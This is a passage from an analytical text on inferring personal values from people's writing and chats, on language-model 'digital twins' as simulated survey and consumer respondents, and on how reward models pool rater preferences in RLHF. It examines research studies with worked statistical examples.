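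Like a list of forbidden Facebook pages, a list of excluded topics can miss indirect clues. A woman who asks for headscarf patterns, bland recipes and ginger tea may be having chemotherapy, even if she never mentions an illness. Keeping ads away from health questions also doesn't, by itself, stop those questions from affecting ads in later chats. Users can't easily check whether this happens because they aren't shown why the software chose an ad.

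The best argument for advertising is that it funds access for people who can't or won't pay. OpenAI argued that ads would let more people use its tools with fewer limits, and a student who can't afford a subscription may reasonably prefer a few ads to a worse assistant. Relevant ads can also be useful to users, such as someone planning a hike who may need boots. Anthropic objected that ads would change an assistant's incentives. If a user says he is sleeping badly, a company that earns money from ads has a reason to steer him towards a purchase, whether or not it would help.

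Advertising can pay for a free assistant without a profile of each user. A request for advice on hiking boots is enough to justify showing an ad for boots, whatever the person said last month. Neumann and colleagues found that what people said they read identified IT buyers better than labels inferred from browsing did. Past conversations are probably much better evidence than a broker's cookies, so choosing ads based on those conversations may well increase revenue. But to justify the loss of privacy, a company should compare that revenue with what it would earn by using only the current question.

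## Values read from text by software

Software can use a person's writing to infer their value profile, a record of how important each of a set of values is to them. It can therefore profile people who never fill in a questionnaire or click a Like button but may write hundreds of messages a week. Businesses could buy such profiles by 2015, and researchers now produce them with language models.

### IBM Personality Insights

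IBM's service for this, Personality Insights, became generally available in February 2015, according to the software vendor Courseplay. A client submitted a person's emails, text messages, tweets or forum posts and received scores for the Big Five traits, twelve needs and five values. IBM could also infer the person's "consumption preferences" from these results.

IBM built the service using writing by people who had also taken psychological questionnaires. The software represented each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts, such as "charity" and "volunteering", had similar numbers. It learned which patterns of words went with which questionnaire scores, much as Kosinski and colleagues had done with Likes. It then scored people who had never taken the questionnaires. *Watson Personality Insights*, a guide for developers, lists a paper called "25 Tweets to Know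 You" for the science behind the service. The guide also links to a sample application that matched Twitter users with celebrities who had similar personalities, needs and values.

A score learned in this way estimates how the person would have answered a questionnaire, and those answers may only weakly predict what they will buy. Suppose again that valuing security correlates at 0.14 with buying a burglar alarm, and that the text score correlates at 0.3 with the questionnaire score. If the text score has no other connection with buying alarms, its correlation with buying them is only 0.3 × 0.14, or about 0.04.

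The profiles were offered to marketers for familiar purposes. GigaOm's *What is IBM Watson™ Personality Insights?* lists consumer values among the commercially useful details in a report. Audiense's *How is the Personality tab calculated?*, a help page for a marketing tool, suggests using the five values to win and keep customers.

IBM stopped accepting new users for Personality Insights on 1 December 2020 and planned to close the service a year later. These dates come from IBM's notice, as quoted in *性格分析APIの「Personality Insights」が提供終了になるので代替APIを探してみた* (2021), a Japanese developer's guide to possible replacements. In Jones's forum thread, *Watson PI Deprecated*, Sean Sodha replied for IBM that the service had been "frozen" for several years. Clients had been using a product IBM no longer developed, so it had not been updated as the way people write online changed.

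### Values in people's own words

In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Stillwell, Mihalcea and colleagues (2015) doubted that a questionnaire was the right standard for such software. They collected writing, questionnaire answers and everyday behaviours from 767 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and compared the values in people's own words with those from the questionnaire. They noted that the most popular measures of values are only tenuously linked to everyday behaviour, and judged questionnaires inadequate for something as complicated as values. They then applied their findings to the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users.

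A weak link with behaviour isn't enough to reject a values questionnaire, because almost any act serves several values and depends on circumstances. Text analysis also has an unfair advantage over questionnaires when the behaviour is measured from text too. A father who mentions his children when he writes about what matters to him will probably mention them again when he writes about his weekend. His two texts would match even if he spent no more time with his family than another father who writes mostly about football.

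### A month of chats

With a language model, researchers don't need to first collect thousands of texts with matching questionnaire scores. They can give the model one person's messages and ask it to fill in the questionnaire as that person would. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested this with 20 people from 15 cultural backgrounds, recruited through personal and professional networks. Their average age was 23.

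Each participant chatted with "Day", a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and had instructions to behave like a human friend. The average participant sent 159 messages over 24 days. Day's basic instructions didn't mention values, because the researchers wanted them to come up naturally. But another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, planned the sessions from earlier chats, and one version of its instructions included a question about the user's "core motivations, fears, values". The chats may therefore have revealed more than ordinary small talk would.

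The participants also completed the 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which covers his 19 narrower values on a scale from 1 to 6. Gemini answered the same items for each participant, using the chats. The table shows how well the two sets of answers matched for some of the values. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The last column shows how consistent Gemini's answers to the three items for each value were.

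| Value | Same answer | Within one point | Weighted kappa | Consistency of Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Stimulation | 34.9% | 61.9% | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Societal security | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Face (avoiding humiliation) | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Independent thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
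| All 19 values | 30.1% | 63.6% | 0.25 (mean) | 0.78 (median) |

Agreement within one point is weak evidence of accuracy. Two people who ticked boxes at random would agree that closely 44% of the time, and close agreement is even more likely when nearly everybody gives high ratings. That probably explains the result for independent thought, where Gemini's ratings were usually close but barely distinguished people who valued it more from those who valued it less.

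Across all the values, the inferred and self-reported scores correlated at about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate. Gemini tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Part of the correlation may come from priorities that most young people share, such as putting loyalty to friends above power over others. To find out what the chats added, a researcher could give every participant the same typical profile and see how closely it matches their self-reported scores.

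Some of the inferences relied on little evidence. Gemini gave one man a low score for wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab, although he had rated being wealthy at 5. It gave another man a 5 for wanting power over people because he enjoyed provoking the chatbot, but he gave himself a 2 and said he was only curious.

In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants thought the chart from their own questionnaire represented them better, and five preferred Gemini's. The questionnaire chart had an advantage, because people may have recognised their own answers. Two of the five who preferred Gemini's chart blamed the way they had filled in the questionnaire. One had misread some questions, and the other said that Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of the scale. Most participants found the technology impressive, but 17 worried about companies using it to build value profiles.

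### When models agree

In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) checked whether the choice of model makes much difference. They gave 12 language models 245 conversations from their own chats with four groups of friends. Each model rated from 1 to 5 how strongly one person expressed each of Schwartz's ten values, or answered "no data". When two models both gave a rating, their ratings differed by 0.84 points on average.

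Random ratings spread evenly over the scale would differ by 1.6 points on average, so the models did agree to some extent. But if every rating were a 3 or a 4, chosen by coin toss, the average difference would be only 0.5. The figure also leaves out disagreement about whether a conversation contained any evidence. Twelve models form 66 pairs, which makes 161,700 possible comparisons, but Koo and colleagues could use only 53,389. In the other two thirds, at least one model had answered "no data" or failed to produce a usable response.

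Averages over many conversations were more stable. When the researchers averaged each model's ratings for a group of friends and ranked the ten values, the rankings from two models had a correlation of 0.81 on average. The correlation was lowest, at 0.69, for the group with only 24 conversations.

All this is evidence that the profiles are reliable, since a different model would give a similar one. They may still not be valid, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. One participant in the main study had a chat full of threatening and religious language, which came from silly photographs and a running joke about *The Exorcist*. Twelve models given only the words could easily all rate him as devout. The results for "face" in Yun and colleagues' study show that a single model's answers can also be consistent without being valid. A woman had told Day that she lived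 as if she were embarrassed to exist, and Gemini interpreted this as concern for what others thought of her. That misreading would affect all three items about humiliation, so the answers would be consistent but wrong.

Koo and colleagues also judged the quality of smaller models by their similarity to GPT-5.2, the largest proprietary model they tested. Gemma 3, which they chose because they could run it privately, scored 0.969 out of 1. However, their measure, cosine similarity, gives high scores to almost any two lists of positive ratings. For example, ratings of 5, 4 and 3 on three values have a similarity of 0.92 to ratings of 3, 4 and 5, even though the priorities are opposite.

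### Values that change with the relationship

For the main study, 18 people supplied 79 chat histories from services such as WhatsApp, Discord and Slack. Koo and colleagues split each history into conversations at every gap of more than two hours, and Gemma rated each conversation. The researchers then made a separate profile for each friend, relative, colleague or group.

The profiles differed enough to help identify a relationship. A simple classifier given the ratings for a new conversation picked the right relationship 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance. Topics explain some of the differences. One man scored high on achievement in a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible. Roles matter as well. A student who led one group project and was an ordinary member of another scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in the project he led.

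Before seeing their profiles, participants judged up to ten statements such as "I show more achievement toward my adviser than toward my brother". Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the software about the direction of the difference 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The statements covered the largest differences the software had found for each person, so the software would probably do worse on smaller ones.

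These shifts make it hard to give each person a single profile. If the student scores 4 for power in the project he leads and 2 in the other, the average of 3 describes him in neither, and it will rise if he writes more messages as a leader. He may also value power equally in both projects but have more occasion to show it in one. Koo and colleagues therefore call what they measure "demonstrated values" and don't treat it as an estimate of what a person values in general. The chats also leave out a good deal. One participant, for example, texted his friends but phoned his father about anything important.

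### Readers who see different values

People also disagree about which values a piece of writing expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 Americans rate posts from X, formerly Twitter. After some training and a short test, each person rated 30 posts from 0 to 6 on each of 19 values. The 5,211 posts typically had six readers each. The table shows how closely one reader's ratings of a post matched those from other sources.

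| Compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another reader | 0.201 |
| The average of the other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, trained on 600 posts that readers agreed about | 0.294 |
| The same model, adjusted to the individual reader | 0.334 |

The measure penalizes disagreement heavily. If two people each see a single, different value in a post and agree that the other 17 are absent, their correlation is slightly below zero. But readers did disagree about what posts expressed. When an American football player thanked a childhood teacher in one post, one reader saw gratitude to people who help us, and another saw a story about success. For eight of the 19 values, people's own values helped predict how often they saw that value in posts, which suggests that they partly read their own concerns into what others write.

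Carelessness surely explains some of the disagreement between readers, but not all of it. Epstein and colleagues adjusted the model to each reader using that reader's answers to 25 calibration questions. Those answers improved predictions of how the same person would rate other posts, which would not happen if the disagreement were only random error. They conclude that such posts don't always have one correct label, and that a majority vote hides differences that researchers should study.

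This is a convincing account of what readers see, but it doesn't establish what the author values, because the researchers didn't ask the authors. If half the readers think a joke about church expresses tradition and half think it mocks tradition, the author still has some attitude to religion, but the joke is poor evidence of it. A system that profiles authors should therefore treat disagreement among readers as a reason for uncertainty. If it is trained on the majority's answer instead, it may draw confident conclusions from posts that don't support them.

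### What to compare a profile with

Researchers can't say how accurate a value profile is until they choose a reference answer, and the studies chose different ones.

| Reference answer | Used by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | IBM, Yun and colleagues | People misread items or describe who they would like to be |
| Own judgement before seeing the profile | Koo and colleagues | People may not notice small differences in how they behave |
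| Own judgement after seeing the profile | Yun and colleagues | The profile can change the judgement |
| Other readers | Epstein and colleagues | Readers disagree and don't know the author |
| Later behaviour | None of the three recent studies | Acts depend on circumstances and serve several values |

Whether an inferred value score counts as accurate can depend on whether it is checked against a person's questionnaire answers or their behavior. A historian in Yun and colleagues' study rated caring for nature at 5, while Gemini gave her a 2. She replied that she did care a lot but wasn't "doing much to contribute to the cause", and thought the distinction was fair. Gemini's score didn't match her own, but it might have predicted her donations to conservation better than her own rating.

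Which standard is right depends on the purpose. A charity that wants to know whether the historian will donate should test profiles against donations. Someone who wants to represent her views on a new environmental law needs to know what she cares about, even if she has never acted on it.

This research clearly lacks evidence about people's later behaviour. Researchers could test whether profiles from chats are better than age, income and a questionnaire at predicting who later volunteers, donates or changes jobs. They would have to exclude anything people had already planned. If a woman writes that she has signed up to help at a food bank, software can predict her volunteering without inferring anything about her values.

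### Vague and persuasive profiles

People readily accept vague descriptions of themselves, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum effect. This makes their own judgement an unreliable standard, although it is easy to collect and seems respectful. In a study by Yun and colleagues, a model answered five questions, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society, in four different ways for each participant. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, without knowing how the model had produced it. The scores below run from 0% (not like me at all) to 100% (very much like me).

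| Basis of the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 77% |
| The participant's questionnaire scores | 73% |
| Random scores | 51% |
| The opposite of the participant | 35% |

Answers based on random values still scored 51%, and some participants said they gave these answers middling ratings because the content was nice or general enough to fit anyone. The chat-based answers should therefore be judged against 51% rather than zero. The chat-based answers also copied the participants' way of writing, and participants rated style and content together, so the small lead over the questionnaire-based answers may have little to do with values.

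People can easily reject a profile that describes their opposite. A harder test would be to show each participant their own profile and one of someone of the same age and background, both written in equally pleasant language, and ask which was theirs. If participants chose correctly only half the time, the profiles would contain nothing personal that they could recognise, even if they liked what they read.

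Explanations can make a wrong profile more convincing. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country at 5. Gemini rated it at 2 for him, explaining that he didn't think about it, but the subject had never come up. After reading the explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true." By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, but some had changed their view of themselves to fit the explanation. Koo and colleagues avoided this problem in their main test by collecting people's judgements first.

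### Values that never came up

The task was partly responsible for Gemini's mistake about the secure country. Yun and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 6 on every item and gave no option for "no evidence". Few people discuss national defence or family customs with a new friend, so a month of chats will always leave some items without evidence.

Koo and colleagues included a "no data" option, which was used often. In their main study, only 18% of conversations received a rating for tradition and 21% for universalism, compared with more than 94% for self-direction. Suppose a religious man expresses tradition strongly, at 5, in 18% of his conversations and never mentions it in the rest. If the software rates silence as 1, his average is (0.18 × 5) + (0.82 × 1), or about 1.7, and he appears to reject tradition. If it leaves out the silent conversations, his score is 5.

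The "no data" option has to be explained carefully. In early tests, 38% of Gemma's ratings were 1, meant to show that the person acted against the value, compared with 3.4% of GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 returned "no data" in about seven out of ten cases where Gemma gave a 1. After Koo and colleagues added a warning that absence of evidence is not evidence of opposition, the number of 1s fell by 53%. Some of the remaining 1s were defensible, because the two models had different standards for how much evidence a rating needs.

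False low scores also distort the rest of a profile once researchers subtract the person's average rating from each score. If software rates 19 values and gives a 2 instead of a 5 to five that the text doesn't mention, the person's average falls by about 0.8 points, and the other 14 values all look about 0.8 points more important than they should.

Not mentioning a value can be weak evidence that a person doesn't hold it strongly. Suppose 30% of people value tradition highly, and 40% of them would mention it in a month of chats, compared with 10% of everyone else. If someone doesn't mention it that month, the chance that they value it highly falls from 30% to 22%. Software that reads chats could, like a hierarchical choice model, keep its estimate close to the population average when it has little data about a person. It could also mark the score as a guess, so that anyone who needs a better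 answer knows to ask the person.

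## Language models as stand-ins for consumers

A language model that can fill in a values questionnaire from someone's chats can also answer questions that nobody has asked that person, such as whether they would buy a new toothpaste. Market researchers now use models this way, as simulated respondents. Some represent a type of consumer, and others, called digital twins, represent one real person. The polling company YouGov (2026) markets digital twins to businesses, and a webinar from its rival Ipsos, *Accelerating Innovation Development with Synthetic Data*, recommends synthetic data for testing products and product ideas.

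### Descriptions, past answers and interviews

The cheapest input to collect is a demographic description. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2022) introduced this method using GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and called it silicon sampling. A researcher turns the facts about each respondent in a real survey into a short first-person backstory, such as "I am a 52-year-old woman from Ohio and a political moderate", and has the model answer a question in that role. Because the backstories come from real respondents, the simulated sample has the same mix of ages, races and parties as the survey, even if the model's training text does not. GPT-3's answers reproduced attitude patterns found in American surveys.

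A model can be given more detail about a person by including their earlier survey answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and prices. People took 145 minutes on average to answer them. Companies with loyalty-card records and repeat surveys may not need to collect anything new. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, imitated that situation by building digital twins of 500 Germans from an existing household survey. They held back 183 questions to test the twins.

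The most detailed input is a long interview. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The interviewer followed a script written by sociologists, with topics ranging from life stories to views on policing, and generated its own follow-up questions. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

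### Accuracy and people's own consistency

Participants and their simulations then did the same tasks. They answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and 44 Big Five items. They also played five economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger, and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the tasks.

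On the General Social Survey, the simulations gave the participant's answer 68.85% of the time, while the participants repeated their own answers only 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second and reported a relative accuracy of 85%. They did this because nobody can fully predict an unstable answer. If a woman says in June that taxes are too high and in July that they are about right, a simulation that matches her first answer will miss her second, and the miss is counted as the simulation's mistake in its raw accuracy.

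But 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because a simulation can score high without any information about the individual. A later version of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, includes the accuracy of predicting that everyone gives the most common answer to each question. The last column below shows how much of the gap between that score and people's own consistency each method closes.

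| Basis of the answers | Same answer as the person | Relative accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everybody | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A demographic description was therefore hardly better than no description. An interview got halfway, which is impressive because the interviewer never asked the questions being predicted. The interview also didn't have to be very long. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%.

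In the original version, simulations based on interviews clearly beat those based on survey answers. Both the model and the test have changed since then. The first version hid all the person's answers in the same category as the question, while the later one hid only the answers the model had to predict. It is easy to predict someone's view on one kind of public spending when the model is given their views on five others. A company asking about a new kind of product may have no answers to similar questions.

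A simulation can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them, so people's own consistency isn't a true upper limit on accuracy. Suppose a man answers yes to a question 90% of the time, depending on his mood. Two of his answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a simulation that always answers yes will be right 90% of the time. Its relative accuracy, the second figure divided by the first, is 110%. A relative accuracy of 100% therefore wouldn't mean that the simulation had captured everything that could be known about him.

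The economic games are closest to shopping because participants could win real money. The extra information did not make the simulations more accurate in these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, their predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, whatever their input. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

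### A matching average with the wrong people

A simulation can match a survey's average exactly without identifying which customers would buy a product. Suppose 1,000 people say whether they would buy a new oat drink, and 600 say yes. A model that simulates each person could also produce 600 yeses, but assign them to the right people no better than chance.

| | Simulated yes | Simulated no |
|---|---|---|
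| Real yes | 360 | 240 |
| Real no | 240 | 160 |

In both the real and the simulated survey, 60% of respondents would buy the drink. But only 520 of the 1,000 simulated answers match the real person's, the number expected from shuffling the real answers. Predicting that everyone would buy the drink would give 600 correct answers. If the company sends samples to the 600 simulated buyers, 60% of the recipients will be real buyers, the same share as if it had picked recipients at random (a lift of 1).

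The problem can remain even when the averages match for each group. If 70% of the women and 50% of the men would buy the drink, and the model matches both percentages but assigns answers at random within each sex, 54% of its answers will be correct. Their correlation with the real answers will be only 0.04.

Some correlations make simulations look better at telling people apart than they are. Park and colleagues correlated simulated and actual scores on five traits within each person, and simulations based on demographics reached 0.73. Yet the simulations' average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as giving every participant the sample's average scores. Most people probably rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a single typical profile will resemble nearly everyone's. A marketer who wants to know whether simulations can identify the more adventurous customers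 needs a correlation across people for each question.

### The digital-twin mega-study

Peng and colleagues, including the marketing scholar Olivier Toubia, measured this by inviting people who already had digital twins to take part in 19 new studies. The studies had 164 outcomes, from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to whether people would share a news article. In an earlier test, Toubia and others had found that these twins reached a relative accuracy of 88% on questions held back from the original survey. The new studies were much more varied and included material that no model could have seen in training.

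Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, with distance measured as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

| Basis of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
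| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with all the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The detailed profile did not measurably improve accuracy, but it did raise the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how both can happen, using the example of two people who answer 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while twins based on the detailed profile might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is one point off in both cases, but the detailed twins put the two people in the right order.

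Choosing customers depends on ranking them, so the higher correlation has some value. In the earlier example of households that buy an average of ten packs a year, the top fifth by score would buy about 12.0 packs with demographic simulations and 12.8 with detailed twins. That is a modest gain for a questionnaire lasting nearly two and a half hours. The correlations are low partly because people's answers are themselves unreliable. But even if the outcomes had a reliability of only 0.5, the standard correction for unreliability, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904, would raise the higher correlation from 0.197 to only 0.28.

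Switching models didn't solve the problem. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down. They found that the detailed twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people themselves. Park and colleagues found the reverse with Claude Opus 5.5. Their simulations based on surveys and interviews agreed with the person 73% of the time and with an uninformed simulation 64%. The better model may explain part of the difference, but the General Social Survey is also much closer to the information given to the simulations than an unfamiliar study is. A company testing something new should expect results closer to those of Peng and colleagues' mega-study.

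### Too little variation within groups

In the mega-study, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This may be partly because models give the most likely response each time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a model that chose the same option in all 200 calls. The same model correctly gave 70% and 30% when asked once how answers would divide. A researcher who wants only the overall split should therefore ask for it directly, but will then have no individual respondents to study.

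When a model's answers vary less than people's, marketers can underestimate demand for a niche product, which depends on a few enthusiasts. On the General Social Survey, Claude Opus 5.5 produced 70% of the human spread when given only demographics, and 87% when surveys and interviews were added. If people's interest in a product follows a bell curve with a mean of 3 on a five-point scale and a standard deviation of 1.2, about 11% of them score above 4.5. A model that reproduced only 70% of that spread would put about 4% above 4.5, and a company might drop a product that one person in nine badly wants.

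Simulated differences between groups, by contrast, are often too large. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of a Pew Research Center study, reports that simulated respondents exaggerate demographic differences and make some answers look nearly universal. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), the study's overview, found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. In the mega-study, twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so a company's simulations may well be least accurate for the customers it knows least about.

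A group's simulated members can also sound like an outsider's idea of them. In 2025 Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson argued that this happens because the training text that mentions a group is often written by people outside it. A model answering as a blind person, for example, may draw on what sighted people imagine blindness is like. In their tests, models' answers for some groups were closer to outsiders' imitations than to what members wrote about themselves. A company that used such answers to design a product for blind people could end up confirming its own assumptions.

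Exaggerated differences are a particular danger for segmentation. Answers to pairs of survey questions had an average correlation of 0.12 among Park and colleagues' participants, 0.36 in simulations based on demographics, and still 0.21 in simulations based on surveys and interviews. An analyst who clustered the simulated answers would find clearer types than exist among the participants, and might take this as proof that the segments were real.

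Language models can predict some differences between groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested whether they could predict the direction in which a group's answers differ. Claude Opus 5 was right 82.9% of the time and Opus 5.5 80.9%, compared with 76.8% for an ordinary statistical model based on demographics. A method that predicted no differences would score 50%. The improvement over the statistical model is real but small, and a company could use the language models' predictions to decide which groups to interview first.

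### Wording, settings and unfamiliar questions

Simulated answers also depend on choices that should make no difference. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* that small changes in wording altered ChatGPT's answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. Changing the order in which a prompt lists a person's characteristics can move an estimate of public opinion by ten points or more.

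*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* (2025) examines four choices a researcher makes in such a simulation: the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, the amount of demographic detail, and how the model receives the answer scale. With three options for each, there are 81 possible simulations. If the researcher runs them all and reports the one that best matches a known survey, some of the match will be luck. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that a quick simulation method with GPT-5.4 did at least as well as a slower one, but both diverged meaningfully from human samples.

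A language model's accuracy on familiar questions can be a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that one system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. This matters for consumer research because the appeal of an unreleased shampoo isn't documented online the way Trump's approval rating is. The report comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the answer.

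Elections allow a stricter test, because nobody can look up the result when the prediction is made. In 14 Senate races in 2026, synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points and polling averages by 6.4, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. The simulations did worse but were not hopeless, and 14 races are too few to settle how large the difference usually is.

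### Pilots, screening and correction

Most of these failures matter less if a company uses simulated consumers only to decide what to ask real ones. A researcher can use them to find confusing questions before paying for a survey, or to narrow a hundred slogans to ten. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that marketing researchers have mainly proposed them for such early work.

The best evidence for screening product ideas comes from the consultancy PyMC Labs and the toothpaste maker Colgate-Palmolive. In their method, a model writes a reaction to an idea, such as "I might try it if it cost no more than my usual brand". Software then compares the meaning of the reaction with a reference statement for each point on a rating scale and spreads the answer over the points it resembles. Across 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses, the method ranked ideas with about 90% of the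 reliability that people achieve when they answer twice. It also kept a realistic spread of answers. However, *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the method was compared with what people said they would buy, not with what they bought.

Ranking products is easier than predicting their sales or how individual buyers will respond. If simulated shoppers rate every toothpaste half a point too high, the best one still comes first. This may explain why Colgate's results are so good when the mega-study's are so poor. However, a company that screens ideas with simulated shoppers may reject one that would have sold well without realizing it. It could check for this by testing a few rejected ideas with human respondents.

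Simulated pilot experiments need similar care. Across the five psychology experiments, effects in Park and colleagues' best-informed simulations correlated at 0.92 with those among people but were typically 4.9 times as large. A researcher who planned a study around the simulated effect would recruit far too few participants, since detecting an effect a fifth as large takes about 25 times as many people. After the data were collected but before the later revisions, three of the paper's authors co-founded Simile, a company that sells such simulations. They nevertheless write that their findings don't establish that simulations can replace human observations.

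Simulating more twins won't correct a bias they share. In the mega-study, their average differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues consider about as accurate as surveying ten people.

A small human sample can fix this. Suppose a company has twins of 10,000 customers and asks 100 of the real customers to rate a new product. Their ratings average 3.6, while their twins' ratings average 4.1 and those of all 10,000 twins average 4.0. The twins' ratings are clearly too high, but the company needs only the difference between 4.1 and 4.0. That difference suggests that the 100 customers happen to be slightly keener than the rest, so the company should lower its estimate a little below 3.6.

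*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) argues that twins should be judged by how many human respondents they save in this kind of estimate, not by how closely they resemble people. With very many twins and the best possible adjustment, the saving depends on r, the correlation between twins and people:

equivalent number of respondents = actual number of respondents ÷ (1 − r²)

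At the mega-study's correlation of 0.197 between twins' answers and those of the people they model, adding twins to a survey of 100 respondents makes its average about as precise as a survey of 104 people, whereas a correlation of 0.7 would make it as precise as a survey of 196. Even a company that wants only a reliable average therefore needs twins whose answers reflect the differences between its customers.

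## Assistants that adapt to a user's values

Millions of people use the same AI assistant, and they don't all want the same kind of answer. Developers usually train assistants on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same question. A reward model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers with high predicted scores. The usual reward model uses the two-option logit formula from marketing's choice models, with one set of weights for all raters, as if they were a single market segment.

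### One reward model for everybody

Raters might compare a blunt review of a user's short story with a gentle one. If 60% of raters always choose the blunt review and 40% always choose the gentle one, the scores that best fit their choices put the blunt review ahead by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Training then favours blunt reviews for everybody, although 40% of users would always reject them.

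The reward model would learn the same lead of 0.41 if all the raters were nearly indifferent and each chose the blunt review 60% of the time. In that case, giving everyone blunt reviews would do little harm. The pooled choices don't show whether raters share a mild preference or are deeply split.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when ratings depend on information missing from a reward model's input, such as who the rater is, a model trained on the pooled ratings ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. If raters compare every pair equally often, an answer's rank depends on the average share of comparisons it wins.

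This rule can produce odd results. Suppose the developer adds a vague review to the comparisons. The 60% who like bluntness rank the vague review last, and the other 40% rank it between the gentle review and the blunt one.

| Review | Wins against blunt | Wins against gentle | Wins against vague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

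The gentle review now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about it and the vague review is nobody's favourite. Raters can also exploit the rule. If those who like bluntness pretended to prefer the vague review to the gentle one, the gentle review's average would fall to 40% and the blunt review would win again.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an assistant for college applicants, most of them from high-income families. Most raters would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. If the information slightly annoys 80 students and lets 20 others afford college, mentioning it is clearly better on average, but it loses 80% of the comparisons. The researchers proved that no method can always recover average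 benefit from such comparisons, however many there are. They also warn that giving more weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Pooling does less harm when raters differ only by random noise of the same kind for every answer, because the pooled ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. To detect more serious disagreement, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. Developers can treat a wide range as a warning that raters disagree, but they can't tell from it what any particular user wants.

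### A hidden variable for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, gave the reward model a second input, z, a list of numbers that represents one user. With r as the score of an answer, the logit formula becomes:

P(the user prefers A to B) = exp(r(A, z)) ÷ (exp(r(A, z)) + exp(r(B, z)))

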